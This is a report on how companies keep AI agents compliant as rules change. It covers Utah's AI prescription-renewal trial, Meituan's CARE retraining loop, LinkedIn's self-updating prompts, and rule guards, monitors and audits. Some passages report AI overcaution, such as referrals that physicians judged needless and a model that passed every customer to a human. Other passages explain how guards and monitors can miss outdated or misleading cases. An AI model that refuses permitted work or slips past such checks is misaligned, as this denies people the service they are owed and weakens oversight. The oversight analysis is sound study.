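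The 97% figure is biased in the AI's favor because physicians reviewed a renewal again only when the first physician had objected, so the procedure could not correct renewals that the first physician wrongly approved. Doctronic also used its own reviewers, and the sample was small. The state has since started an independent evaluation.

The AI referred the remaining 28% of requests to a physician, who considered 31% of those referrals overcautious, or about 9% of all requests (0.28 × 0.31).

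Doctronic would have failed Legion's 98% test on either figure, but the comparison may be unfair because the two companies handle different drugs. *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the medical board, reports that physicians agreed with the AI about as often as with each other. If physicians agree with each other on only nine cases in ten, 98% agreement with an AI could mean that its cases are unusually simple or that the physicians are approving its recommendations without much thought.

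About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page stated that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic rated the risk in its disagreement cases as minor to moderate at most. Outside testers had found possible weaknesses in how the system handled deliberate attempts to mislead it. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had planned to measure most of them in later phases.

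Eleven of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter in April asking the state to suspend the trial immediately. The board had learned about the trial only after it began. The American College of Physicians also objected to renewals without a physician's review at the time. The state refused to suspend the trial, mainly because physicians were still approving every renewal.

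It did make changes, including better record-keeping requirements and clearer liability terms. The state's slides mention one drug removed from the list, while HealthDay reports two. Nolla met the board before its own trial began. A physician chosen by the board oversees the reviews.

Doctronic was still in the first phase after seven months, so the published results don't show how safely the AI works without prior approval. The agreement lasts 12 months from signing. The published copy carries an electronic certificate from October 2025, but the board dates the agreement to 6 January 2026. The first term would therefore end in October 2026 or January 2027, unless the state extended it.

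### Fast edits and slow permission

A review loop works best when a company can release many small corrections quickly. Change control requires it to document and test each one, and sometimes to wait for permission. How much this slows a correction depends on whether the company planned for that kind of change:

| Rules | What the company can do under its own procedures | What needs more |
|---|---|---|
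| EU AI Act, once the duties apply | Make changes that it planned and documented in its original assessment | A "substantial modification" needs a new assessment |
| EU bank software rules | Release a change after testing and approving it internally | An emergency fix needs documentation and approval afterwards |
| FDA change control plan | Make the changes described in the authorised plan | A significant change outside the plan usually needs a new application |
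| Utah's Doctronic agreement | Update clinical guidelines and safety settings, which the proposal provides for | Changing the proposal needs written approval |

Under the AI Act, a modification is substantial if the provider didn't plan for it and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the system's intended purpose. Updating a tax rate in a skill probably wouldn't qualify, but letting a document checker start refusing loans probably would. A bank that makes a substantial modification to a vendor's agent can become the provider and take on the provider's duties.

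The Act may also discourage larger repairs. If a private company's high-risk system was already on the market before the relevant date, the Act generally applies to it only if its design later changes significantly. A company with an old lending agent could therefore have a legal reason to leave a poor design in place.

Doctronic's plans show why change control matters. Co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since physicians had considered some referrals overcautious. A review loop should produce this kind of edit, but the edit would also make the system less cautious after physicians had checked the earlier version. The agreement's review protocol doesn't restart the count of 250 patients after an update. The state says it isn't rushing to reduce the caution, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with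 AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

TechTarget also cites Michelle Mello, a Stanford health-law scholar, who warns that vendors may make large changes to an AI tool with less scrutiny once an institution has accepted it. Many small edits could also add up to a large change that gets less scrutiny, unless the regulator compares each new version with the last one it approved.

If the law changes, waiting for permission can leave an agent following the old rule. Doctronic's agreement requires the company to obey new laws during the trial. If a new law affects the agreement and the parties can't agree on an amendment, the agreement ends on the day the law took effect. Under a literal reading, if a law took effect on 1 March and talks failed on 20 March, the state's waiver would have ended on 1 March, and the AI might have been renewing prescriptions without it for 19 days.

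A company can avoid some of the delay by getting a plan for a type of update approved in advance. The plan can name the official source, the tests and the person who will approve the result, and leave the new figure blank. A court ruling or an unexpected change of method may still fall outside the plan.

In that case, the company can usually stop the agent from handling the affected cases before it has permission to correct the agent. Doctronic, for instance, could send every renewal of one drug to a physician while the state considers an amendment. The agent in the earlier example would pass 200 questions a day to staff.

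## Could the model be retrained, or update itself, instead?

Most of the repairs described so far leave the model's weights unchanged. BMO's ESCROW, for example, rewrites skills, and Google's Agent Gym corrects finished output. A company that controls its own model could instead train the new rule into it. It could also let the agent improve from its own failures, so that fewer people have to read its work. Meituan and LinkedIn have each tried a version of this in customer service, where the rules are mostly company procedures rather than law.

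### What it takes to train a rule into a model

Training requires examples, and *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents* (2025) used between 1,000 and 30,000 of them to train models to carry out written procedures without the document in the prompt. One of the models, Qwen-2.5-32B, did better after this training than it had with the full document in its prompt. The method also saves the cost of sending a long document with every request.

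A rule that took effect this morning has no training examples yet. If 200 answers a day involve the new rule and experts correct every one, a company needs five days to collect 1,000 examples and 150 days to collect 30,000. It could have a language model write the examples, but someone would first have to decide what the right answers are, and they could put that decision in the prompt the same day.

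Shu and colleagues at BMO also object that retrained weights are hard to audit or roll back. If the training goes wrong, a company can restore the previous weights, but it then loses everything else the model learned in that run.

Training can disturb unrelated behaviour too. In *CARE*, Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) describe an example from Keeta, the food-delivery service that the Chinese company Meituan runs outside mainland China. They tried several ways of training on 280 corrected mistakes from a customer-service agent. After supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce each corrected reply word for word, the model called tools without stopping, and the researchers abandoned the method after one test case. Direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of the corrected reply relative to the original one, reduced the pass rate on simulated cases from 95.2%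 to 15.1%, because the trained model handed customers to a human in its first turn.

The 280 examples were probably too few, since the same fine-tuning method had worked earlier on about fifty times as much data. Jiang and colleagues gave every method the same training budget and report no separate tuning for the two that failed, so gentler settings might have helped. Still, a company could expect to have only a few hundred examples soon after a rule change.

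Even when training works, it is too slow for some rule changes. Airbnb cut its retraining cycle from three months to weeks, but a tariff can change over a weekend.

### Training a model to follow the text it receives

A company can instead train the model to apply whatever rule is in its input. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a model that receives a policy document and a piece of text, and decides whether the text breaks the policy. A developer changes the policy by editing the document. Older safety classifiers are trained on thousands of labelled examples and never receive the policy itself, so a new policy requires new labels and more training.

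This flexibility takes computing power, and safety reasoning used as much as 16% of the total for some of OpenAI's launches. OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate than this reasoning. Training a rule into a model therefore makes more sense if the rule rarely changes and the company has plenty of examples.

One way to teach a model to use the text is to train it on policies that contradict each other, as Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) did with a small content-moderation model in *CoPE*. In the rent example, the training set might contain the same question about €900 of rent twice. With a page that sets the allowance at €1,000, the right answer would be that nothing is taxable. With a page that sets it at €600, the right answer would be €300. A model that answers from a memorised allowance will get at least one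 of the two wrong, so it has to use the page to get both right.

This training helps only if somebody keeps the text current, because the model will follow last year's version as faithfully as this year's. Molfetta and colleagues found that ordinary models already do much the same with altered legal texts.

### How Meituan retrains its support agent

CARE applies this idea to an agent that handles refunds, missing items and late deliveries in Hong Kong, Saudi Arabia, Brazil and four smaller Gulf states. Meituan wanted to replace GPT-5.4, which was expensive to run, with a smaller model it controlled. It first trained Google's open Gemma model on logged conversations from the existing system, and has since trained each new version using the mistakes of the one before.

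An outside model, such as one of OpenAI's, inspects the agent's live conversations around the clock. Its input leaves out which model wrote the replies and how earlier checks scored them. The system records a failure only if a separate review confirms it with evidence from the log.

The next step is to find the cause of the failure. In one conversation, a customer had paid for desserts from one restaurant and asked why the order wasn't confirmed. The agent reported on an old order from a different restaurant, and showed that order again after the customer corrected it. But the tool that looks up orders had also returned the wrong order. Training on this case could teach the model to work around a broken tool. Where possible, the system therefore replays a failure several times, changing only the model, the procedure or the tool each time. Only the model's own errors go into training, and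 staff repair faulty procedures and tools.

For each of those errors, the system cuts the conversation at the first wrong decision. GPT-5.6 Sol proposes the smallest correction that relies only on what the agent could have known at that moment, and an independent check accepts or rejects it.

The training method that survived the test with 280 examples is called on-policy self-distillation. The model writes a fresh reply at the point where it went wrong. A frozen copy of the same model receives the same conversation, plus an explanation of the mistake and the corrected reply. At each position in the fresh reply, both assign probabilities to the possible next tokens. Training moves the model's probabilities towards those of the informed copy by reducing

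loss = Σ q(v) × ln[q(v) ÷ p(v)]

where q(v) is the informed copy's probability for token v, p(v) is the model's, and the sum covers the copy's 32 likeliest tokens. A negative total counts as zero.

Suppose there are only two possible tokens, one that begins an order lookup and one that begins a refund. If the informed copy gives them 80% and 20%, and the model gives them 20% and 80%, the loss is

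0.8 × ln(4) + 0.2 × ln(0.25) ≈ 0.83

The loss is zero where the two agree, so training concentrates on the few tokens that the correction affects. Jiang and colleagues give this as the reason this method didn't collapse.

Meituan revises its procedures during this process. Each correction includes the version of the procedure in force when the mistake happened, and the checker tests the correction against that version. The training set can therefore contain opposite answers to the same request, each with the text that justifies it. This avoids the problem with BMO's old test cases, which could require a superseded answer from an agent that had only the new skill.

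If a procedure changes between training rounds, staff revise the text in the agent's input and leave the weights unchanged. Retraining is meant to make the agent better at following such revisions, so a revision doesn't have to wait for retraining. New versions went into service 7 to 25 days apart, so a company that waited for the next one would give between 840 and 3,000 wrong answers in the meantime, at 120 a day.

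Before release, software turns the latest procedures into a test with simulated customers and orders. A case passes only if the agent took the required steps, avoided forbidden ones and left the order in the right state. Claiming to have issued a refund isn't enough. The outside model then inspects the transcripts for other failures. A new version can go forward only if its combined score is at least as high as the current version's:

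score = [simulated accuracy + (100 − confirmed failure rate)] ÷ 2

Jiang and colleagues use the term human-on-the-loop for an arrangement in which software produces updates and people control their release. An updated version serves some customers while GPT-5.4 serves others, and a person decides whether to approve it.

### Results after five rounds

The table shows each version's percentages on 559 simulated cases. The last column compares customers' satisfaction with that of customers GPT-5.4 served in the same period.

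| Version | Simulated accuracy | Confirmed failures | Combined score | Satisfaction against GPT-5.4, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first round | 93.0 | 6.42 | 93.29 | −4.6 |
| Round 1 | 93.1 | 4.35 | 94.39 | −8.0 |
| Round 2 | 94.6 | 4.72 | 94.93 | −4.9 |
| Round 3 | 95.3 | 4.47 | 95.42 | −3.1 |
| Round 4 | 95.2 | 4.11 | 95.53 | +0.3 |
| Round 5 | 94.1 | 1.97 | 96.07 | +1.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.8 | 4.60 | 96.10 | – |

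The fall in confirmed failures is a stronger result than the rise in simulated accuracy. The final version had 11 confirmed failures, compared with about 26 for GPT-5.4, a gap that chance would rarely produce. The researchers chose that version from four training variants partly by its score on the same test, but all four had failure rates below 3%. Simulated accuracy rose from 93.0% to 94.1%, a difference of about six cases that could easily be chance. GPT-5.4 still completed about 15 more cases than the final version.

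The last round removed about twelve failures but lost about six passes. The combined score allows this because, unlike BMO's admission rule, it sets no minimum for any part of the result, so a large gain on one measure can offset a decline on the other.

All the failure rates depend on the outside model's judgement, and Jiang and colleagues haven't reported how well it agrees with people. Outside models also diagnosed the mistakes and wrote the corrections for training, so some of the improvement may come from matching their preferences. Customers' ratings are only a partial check on this, because a customer can give five stars to a wrong answer. In those ratings, the original version did significantly worse than GPT-5.4, while the last two were statistically indistinguishable from it.

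Meituan's own staff produced most of this evidence, and it concerns refunds for cold food. More importantly, they tested every version only on the current procedures. They say the benefit of mixing versions is "argued rather than measured", and they haven't measured how well a deployed model follows a revision made after its training. A fair test would give the same model two versions of a procedure and score it separately on each, which they plan to do. CARE is good evidence that a company can retrain a model repeatedly without breaking it, but until they run that test, it only weakly supports the claim that the retrained model copes better when a rule changes.

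Companies may retrain anyway because a small model is cheaper to run. Meituan estimates that fully replacing GPT-5.4 saves 70.5% of the serving cost per order, not counting the cost of research or extra staff.

### LinkedIn's self-updating prompts

In *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) describe a system that rewrites the agent's prompt instead of retraining the model, because support information changes too quickly for retraining. They argue that handwritten prompts and periodic human checks can't keep up with LinkedIn's many products and dozens of languages. One round of writing prompts by hand for a single line of business could take weeks.

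A language model drafts prompts from the company's business rules. The software scores each prompt on test conversations, keeps the highest-scoring prompts, merges pairs of them and makes small changes to the results. It discards any prompt that violates a business rule, however well it scores. The cycle usually runs once a week and takes hours to days.

LinkedIn compared the new system with the old one for two weeks, with customers assigned at random:

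| Measure | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Product and technical questions resolved without a person | 33.7% | 42.7% |
| Cancellations completed without a person | 61.9% | 66.6% |
| Cases sent to the right human team | 38.2% | 68.8% |

These are large gains, and the first comparison covers more than 88,000 conversations. But the first two measures count conversations that no employee had to take over, whether or not the answer was right, so the case of the customer with €900 in rent would count as a success. LinkedIn also changed the prompt, the search and the evaluation together, so the trial can't show whether human checks had held the old system back.

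An offline test has a similar weakness. The new agent made unsupported claims in fewer than 0.1% of its answers, compared with 4.8% to 6.2% for simpler versions. The test counted a claim as unsupported if it didn't appear in the help articles the search had found, so an agent that repeated an outdated article would get a perfect score. LinkedIn restricts searches to the latest snapshot of its articles, which helps only if that snapshot is correct.

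The system still depends on people. They set the business rules, which the software can't change, and staff take over conversations when the AI fails. People also periodically label conversations, and LinkedIn uses the labels to calibrate its automated judge. In one test, the judge matched human labels 87% of the time when it scored support, relevance and completeness separately, but only 67% when it gave a single overall score. Without the labels, LinkedIn couldn't have known that the single score was so much worse. Its case against periodic human checks therefore applies much more to people who inspect the agent's work directly than to people who check the judge.

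### When the written rule is wrong

An agent can also fail by following its instructions exactly. *PolicyBank* (Choi, Yoon et al., 2026) gives the example of an airline whose written rule offers compensation when a flight is delayed and the customer wants to change or cancel it. The airline meant to compensate eligible customers for the delay whether or not they changed or cancelled their flight. An agent that follows the text will wrongly refuse those who keep their booking, and training it to follow text more closely would only make it refuse them more consistently.

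Choi and colleagues, at Google Cloud and the University of Wisconsin–Madison, separate the written policy from the required one, which is what the organisation actually needs. Either can be treated as a function that permits or denies an action in a given situation. The gap between them is the set of cases on which they disagree:

gap = {(situation, action): written(situation, action) ≠ required(situation, action)}

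The PolicyBank system keeps notes on when an agent may use each of its tools, such as the one that cancels a booking. Before launch, a developer tests the agent and explains what it should have done. Another model compares the explanation with the notes and adds or revises an entry, while the agent's weights stay the same.

The researchers tested this on a public set of simulated customer-service tasks in which some official answers contradict the written rules. They treated those answers as the required policy. They then wrote 30 variations, 21 about an airline and 9 about a shop, to see whether a correction carries over to similar cases. The table shows how often Gemini 3 Pro passed the airline variations.

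| Feedback | Passed on one attempt | Passed on all four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0% |
| Pass or fail only | 31% | 0% |
| Pass or fail with an explanation | 74% | 48% |
| Clarified rule written by a person | 90% | 87% |

The researchers looked for gaps in tasks that four leading models had consistently failed, so the 1% doesn't measure how often agents fail in practice. Claude Opus 4.5 started at 30% and reached 72% with explanations. The rise from 31% to 74% is direct evidence that an explanation can teach an agent more than a score does, though it comes from only 21 simulated tasks. The last row matters as much for a company, because it shows that if somebody already knows the right rule, writing it down clearly gives much more consistent results than letting the agent work it out from corrections.

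The agent's revisions can also go too far. The airline's written rule allowed refunds on insured flights for health or weather reasons, but the required policy also covered other unforeseen reasons. After one correction, the agent accepted those reasons, but it also allowed a voluntary cancellation that didn't qualify. It needed another correction to tell the two apart. An error like that does no harm in testing, but a lender's agent making a similar one could approve ineligible applicants for days before anyone corrected it.

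A regulated company also has less freedom to decide that a written rule is wrong, because even a badly worded statute binds it. The company can more easily change its own interpretation, as when a regulator rejects the banking-app screenshots that a lender had accepted as a "reasonable step". PolicyBank could record that correction if the person explaining it has the authority to settle the question. Choi and colleagues assume a trusted developer and leave unreliable feedback to future work. If one reviewer accepts screenshots and another rejects them, the agent's notes might change after every review.

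### Where the human judgement goes

These systems do take over much of the reading and editing, but people still make several of the decisions:

| System | What software does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| CARE | Finds failures, sorts their causes, writes corrections and trains the model | Revise procedures, repair tools, settle some unclear cases and approve releases |
| LinkedIn's | Rewrites prompts, scores them and rolls back bad versions | Set business rules, label conversations and take over failed ones |
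| PolicyBank | Revises the agent's notes on each rule | Explain what the agent should have done |

The same thing happened earlier in content moderation. Jhaver and colleagues, cited by Chakrabarti and colleagues, argue that automation moved human work into monitoring systems, reviewing appeals, explaining decisions and adjusting policies. Some of the work may well have disappeared in these newer systems too, but neither Meituan nor LinkedIn reports how many hours of review it saved.

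Somebody still has to notice and interpret a new law. If nobody revises the company's procedure, a system like CARE will check the agent's replies against the old version and write its simulation test from the same text, so the agent will pass both. LinkedIn's judge would also accept answers that match the old help article, and PolicyBank would correct the agent only after somebody explained the new law.

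Approving a release is harder when the change is in the weights, because a compliance officer has only test results to judge it by, with no revised paragraph to read. She has to decide whether twelve fewer failures are worth six fewer completed cases, and for that she needs to see which cases got worse. The loss may be acceptable if the six cases are spread across unrelated complaints, but she would have reason to refuse the release if they all involve the same legal requirement.

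## How does a review loop compare with prior approval, automatic guards and outside audits?

A review loop usually finds an error after a customer has received it. A company can try to catch errors earlier by having a person approve each output, by using software to block bad actions, or by testing the agent before launch. It can also bring in outside auditors, who review the work even later but don't share the company's assumptions. A new rule reaches each design in a different way, so each lets through a different kind of outdated answer.

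### Prior approval

A person who approves each output can stop even errors that nobody predicted, and she can adapt faster than the agent. If a colleague tells her on Friday about a rule that starts on Monday, she can apply it on Monday even if nobody has updated the agent. But she will probably approve answers based on the old rule if nobody tells her about the change.

The main drawback of prior approval is that every case has to wait. If each approval takes two minutes, an agent that gives 10,000 answers a day needs about 333 hours of approval a day, or roughly 42 full-time staff. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers build agents, describes escalation as a common compromise, triggered by, for example, sensitive data, an irreversible operation or low confidence.

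An agent's accuracy is a poor predictor of how much work it leaves for people. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of the first system's cases but 29.6% of the second's, probably because the second system's confidence was a better guide to its errors.

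An agent may take dozens of actions to finish one task, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* says a person cannot approve each one. It recommends matching oversight to the stakes, so that people approve individual decisions only above a certain value or when the customer is vulnerable.

Too many requests can make approvals less careful, according to *Agent-Native Applications* (2026). *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a limited supply that every request draws on. If that is right, asking about a trivial action makes the next important approval less reliable. Turan's results come from modelling and have not yet been tested in a human study. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic data suggesting that experienced users let more actions through automatically but also interrupt the agent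 more often. These users have moved towards monitoring, which isn't enough where the law requires a person's approval.

A better display may help reviewers less than a company hopes. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies in which people checked the work of an agent that operates a computer. With the usual step-by-step record, they missed small but important errors. A new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but it had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

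### Automatic guards

A guard checks an agent's inputs, outputs or actions as it runs and can block them. It can act immediately on every case, but it enforces only the rules somebody has written into it. Suppose a law caps a loan fee at 5%, and a guard blocks any offer above that. If the cap falls to 4%, the guard will let an illegal 4.5% fee through until someone updates it. If the cap rises to 6% instead, the outdated guard will block legal offers above 5%.

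*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) examined the requirements in three agent benchmarks and found that ordinary code could easily enforce many of them. For example, a guard can block every other tool until the agent has verified the customer's identity.

Other guards use a language model, as Grow Therapy's live safety monitor does. *PolicyGuard* (2026) presents one that reads the whole conversation and the company's rules before the agent acts. With a small model as the agent, the guard raised the share of tasks passed on all four attempts by 16 percentage points. *PolicyGuide* (2026) turns written rules into a workflow and flags any required step the agent has missed. This raised the agent's score on telecom customer-service tasks from 0.19 to 0.61.

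A company can update a guard like PolicyGuard by replacing the text of the rules, as long as the model's verdict depends on that text. In *Verdict Without the Rule*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does. They gave five open models cases from 20 areas of regulation and platform policy, together with the relevant rule. They then deleted the rule, replaced it with an unrelated one, or reversed its obligations by changing "must" to "must not". Deleting the rule changed only 5.3% of verdicts, replacing it changed 8.2%, and reversing it changed 7.0%.

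The four general-purpose models were right about 90% of the time with the rule, and deleting it changed their accuracy by less than four percentage points. They could therefore judge most of the cases correctly without it. In the cases where deleting the rule turned a right verdict into a wrong one, the models followed the rule closely. In the earlier test on European Union law, models also mostly followed the text they received, probably because those questions depended on it.

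The fifth model, Llama Guard 3, was right only 51% of the time and labeled almost everything compliant. Its makers built it to screen for a fixed list of harms, and the researchers adapted it to custom rules, so its score is weak evidence about newer guards designed to read a written policy. All five models are old by 2026 standards.

The experiment still suggests that a guard that recognises violations from general knowledge may keep flagging the same actions after the law has changed. A company can test its own guard by choosing cases that can't be judged without a particular rule, reversing that rule, and counting how many verdicts change.

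### A parcel carrier's rules as code

Rules written as code avoid this problem, because the program has no general knowledge to fall back on. *Trace2Policy* (Zha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a program at a large Chinese logistics carrier, where auditors approve or reject appeals about who is liable for a damaged parcel. The program's rules come from the auditors' own practice, so the case doesn't involve a change in the law.

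Software recorded two expert auditors at work, and a language model drafted 62 rules from the recordings. People then improved the rules over eight rounds. In each round, they tested the rules on 10 to 20 new cases and sorted the mistakes by whether a rule was missing, wrong or in conflict with another.

In the fifth round, accuracy fell from 90% to 70%. The agent had been relying on the liability code shown on the auditors' screen, but that was the current code, which an auditor might have just changed, not the original. The experts knew this from habit, but no document mentioned it.

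For the live system, a person wrote the rules as a Python program and revised it daily for 22 days. The final program has 1,193 lines, about 600 of which make the decisions. It checks its rules in order and decides each case by the first one that applies. The table compares its accuracy with that of approving every appeal.

| Test set | Cases | Accuracy if every appeal is approved | Program's accuracy | Share of correct rejections the program found |
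|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases used to develop the rules | 993 | 74.6% | 79.6% | 39% |
| Separate cases from before the 22 days | 1,462 | 76.6% | 77.3% | 29% |
| Recent week | 894 | 74.6% | 76.8% | 34% |

On the separate cases, the program got only about ten more right than approving everything would have, a difference that could easily be chance. The 22 days of revision raised its accuracy on those cases from 77.0% to 77.3%, but the cases are older than the revisions, so they can't show whether the program kept up with anything new. Accuracy on the recent week rose more, from 75.1% to 76.8%, but the new rules were partly based on that week's cases. The daily revision may have helped, but neither test set can establish that it did.

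The paper describes a 22-day deployment covering 3,349 cases, but that total combines three test sets, two of which predate the 22 days.

The program needs no language-model calls because it approves any appeal that its earlier rules leave undecided. Its code includes a step for passing hard cases to a model, but no case reaches it. Zha and colleagues tested removing the automatic approval and letting Claude Opus 4.6 decide the undecided appeals, which made up between 13% and 20% of the total. Accuracy fell by 1.0 to 4.3 points because the model rejected too many valid appeals.

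Approving by default gives good accuracy because about three-quarters of appeals deserve approval, but the program misses more than 60% of the appeals that auditors would reject. This is an odd tradeoff because a developer noted in a code comment that approvals are irreversible, while staff can reconsider a rejection.

For now, auditors still decide every case, so the program works as an adviser within a prior-approval system. But the auditors see its recommendation before deciding, and their decisions serve as the correct answers in the tests. Zha and colleagues warn that this may have inflated the program's measured accuracy.

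A company facing a change in the law would gain a lot from code like this, because it is readable and gives the same answer to the same case every time. But the program can come to differ from the written rules. On another 139 cases, it scored 74.1%, while approving every case would have scored 77.0%. It missed 23 rejections, 22 of which a language model caught when applying versions of the written rules. Most of the difference was due to one rule, that an appeal without new evidence can't overturn an earlier audit finding. The written rules included it, but nobody had added it to the program.

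### Letting a model propose the guard's rules

*VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026), from Google and the University of North Carolina, uses a language model to propose guard rules, because writing them by hand takes time. A model translates each action the agent is about to take into fixed fields, such as who is acting, what data is involved and who will receive it. Each rule pairs a condition on those fields with a decision, such as refusing an action if the data is confidential and the recipient is outside the organisation.

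When feedback reveals mistakes, a second model proposes up to 30 sets of changes to the rules. Ordinary software then rejects any set in which two rules, r and s, conflict:

decision(r) ≠ decision(s), and some possible action matches both r and s

The software checks every action that the fields can describe, including ones that have never occurred. It then picks a set that passes and does reasonably well at both fixing recent mistakes and preserving earlier correct decisions.

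A new rule doesn't take effect until enough past cases support it. With the paper's settings, it needs 13 supporting cases if none contradict it, about 32 if one does, and about 51 if two do. This is a fairly low threshold. Under the method's own assumptions, a rule with 13 supporting cases and none against still has a 49% chance (0.95¹⁴) of being wrong more than 5% of the time. Reducing that chance to 5% would take 58 supporting cases with none against.

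Nguyen and colleagues tested VEPA on 3,293 recorded agent actions that involved safety and security problems, such as leaks of private data. After each round, they revealed the right answer for half of the cases. They measured performance with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that drops with missed violations and false alarms. On a mixture of all the cases, VEPA scored 0.86, compared with 0.80 for the best alternative, which stores its lessons in ordinary language. VEPA also reversed fewer previously correct decisions, 3.8% against 8.5%. In a separate comparison, removing the software check lowered the score by 0.13, more than removing any other part.

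The 0.86 is based only on actions that VEPA's active rules cover. In separate tests on the three sets of cases, the rules covered 80% to 89% of new actions by the end. A language model can decide the rest, and this combined system also beat the alternatives.

The conflict check proves that the rules never both allow and refuse the same action, but not that they express the law correctly. If a company swapped every "allow" and "refuse", the rules would still pass. The check also doesn't catch mistakes a language model may make when it fills in the fields beforehand. The fields may also be too crude. If a law requires a fee to be "clear and prominent" but the fields record only whether the fee appears, a consistent set of rules will allow it in tiny print.

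A rule change would cause a further problem, because VEPA checks a new rule against all the past cases it applies to. Each case against a rule raises the support it needs by about 19 cases. Suppose reviewers correctly accepted 500 loan quotes without a fee disclosure, and the law then requires one. A rule to refuse such quotes would begin with 500 cases against it and need about 9,500 in its favour. Nguyen and colleagues didn't test what happens when a rule is reversed. A company could add a field showing whether an action came before or after the change, but if it knows the date in advance, it would do better to write the rule by hand.

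### Tests before launch

Pre-launch tests can catch an error before any customer sees it, but only in situations somebody thought to include. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that nobody can list every way an agent might fail, because developers build agents to work without step-by-step instructions. It adds that thorough testing of many-step tasks costs more than most companies can afford.

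A test suite written in March also can't cover a law first proposed in June, so someone has to add dated tests before the law takes effect.

A change made without the tests can lower accuracy, even when an experienced person makes it. At the parcel carrier, a practitioner replaced the 62 rules with a decision tree of four rules without rerunning old cases. On 40 cases set aside for testing, the tree averaged 67.5% accuracy across five models, compared with 75.1% for the original rules.

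### Outside audits

If a compliance team misreads a new law, the mistake goes into the agent's skills, the guard, the tests and the reviewers' training, so comparing them with each other won't reveal it. An outside auditor who reads the law afresh has a better chance of noticing. Internal auditors are independent of the team that runs the agent, but they may still rely on the company's interpretation.

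Auditors can also look for patterns that nobody could see in a single case. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues simulated 200 automated credit assessors judging two groups of equally creditworthy applicants. One group had thin credit files, so its scores were less certain, and the assessors marked down uncertain scores. Each assessor treated applicants with the same score alike, so it always passed its own fairness check. The gap between the groups' approval rates still grew from 5 to 41 percentage points.

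The researchers built the simulation to produce this effect, so it doesn't measure how common the problem is at real banks. It does show why reading individual files isn't enough. An auditor could find the gap by comparing approval rates, and so could the bank if it tracked them.

The weakness of audits is that they can come long after a rule changes. If an auditor comes once a year and a rule changes on a random day, the next audit is six months away on average. At the earlier example's 120 wrong answers a day, the agent would make about 22,000 errors in that time. None of the studies here measured how many such errors outside auditors find.

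### The designs side by side

The speeds in this table are rough estimates, like the earlier ones for changing a prompt or a skill.

| Design | When it acts | How fast it adapts to a new rule | What it covers | Main cost | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review loop | After answers have gone out | Days, once somebody notices the change | A sample, plus topics the company selects | Experts' time for reading and repairs | The first errors reach customers |
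| Prior approval | Before an output takes effect | As soon as the approvers know the rule | Every case that goes to a person | Staff time and delay on each case | Tired or uninformed people approve errors |
| Guard in code | During each case | Hours to weeks, once somebody starts writing it | Every case, but only the rules in the code | Writing and maintaining the code | It enforces an old or misread rule |
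| Guard with a language model | During each case | Minutes to change the text, longer to test it | Every case and every rule in its text | An extra model call for each check | Its verdict may not depend on the new text |
| Tests before launch | Before release | Only when somebody adds new cases | Known situations | Writing and updating the expected answers | Nobody thought of the case that fails |
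| Outside audit | Months later | At the next audit | Overall patterns, a sample, and the company's reading of the law | Fees and staff time | It comes after many errors |

A company can combine these designs and change the mix over time. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues propose five levels of autonomy for an agent, ranging from one where a person approves every output to one where checks happen only after the fact. Violations can lower an agent's level immediately, but raising it requires documented human approval.

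### A new fee disclosure on Monday

In this invented example, a regulator announces on Thursday that from Monday any message quoting a loan's interest rate must also state the total fees. A lender's agent sends 400 such quotes a day, and none of them mention fees.

The rule doesn't define "total fees", so on Friday the compliance officer decides that the term covers the lender's own charges and any broker's fee, but not the charge for an outside valuation. She records this as the company's interpretation. An engineer then rewrites the skill for loan quotes and tests it with different dates. One test fails because the agent leaves the fees out of a quote drafted on Sunday but sent on Monday. The engineer corrects the skill before any customer receives such a quote.

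The engineer also writes a guard that starts at midnight on Sunday. It holds any message that contains an interest rate but no fee total, or a fee total that differs from the one in the loan system. The agent still needs the new skill, because if it left out the fees, the guard would hold all 400 quotes a day and staff would have to finish them by hand.

On Monday, staff approve the first 50 quotes before they go out. They notice that quotes for brokered loans leave out the broker's fee, which the loan system stores separately. The guard missed this because it compares each quote with the same incomplete total. If 5% of quotes involve a broker and staff notice 70% of these errors, they have an 83% chance of catching at least one in the first 50 (1 − 0.965⁵⁰). The engineer corrects the total, and the lender goes back to sampled review.

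The reviewers then find an error that the guard can't recognise. About twice a day, the agent writes that a rate is "just under five per cent" and doesn't mention fees. The guard looks for figures, so it lets these messages through. If reviewers read 10% of the quotes and notice 70% of the errors, they will take about a week to find the first one:

1 ÷ (2 × 0.10 × 0.70) ≈ 7 days

By then, about 14 customers have received an unlawful quote, and the lender has to search its records for them.

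In the autumn, an outside auditor reads the rule and concludes that the valuation charge counts as a fee. The skill, the tests, the guard and the reviewers had all followed the compliance officer's interpretation, so none of them could have caught this. The lender now has months of quotes to correct, but the officer's dated record at least shows which ones.

### The nearest evidence from a rule change

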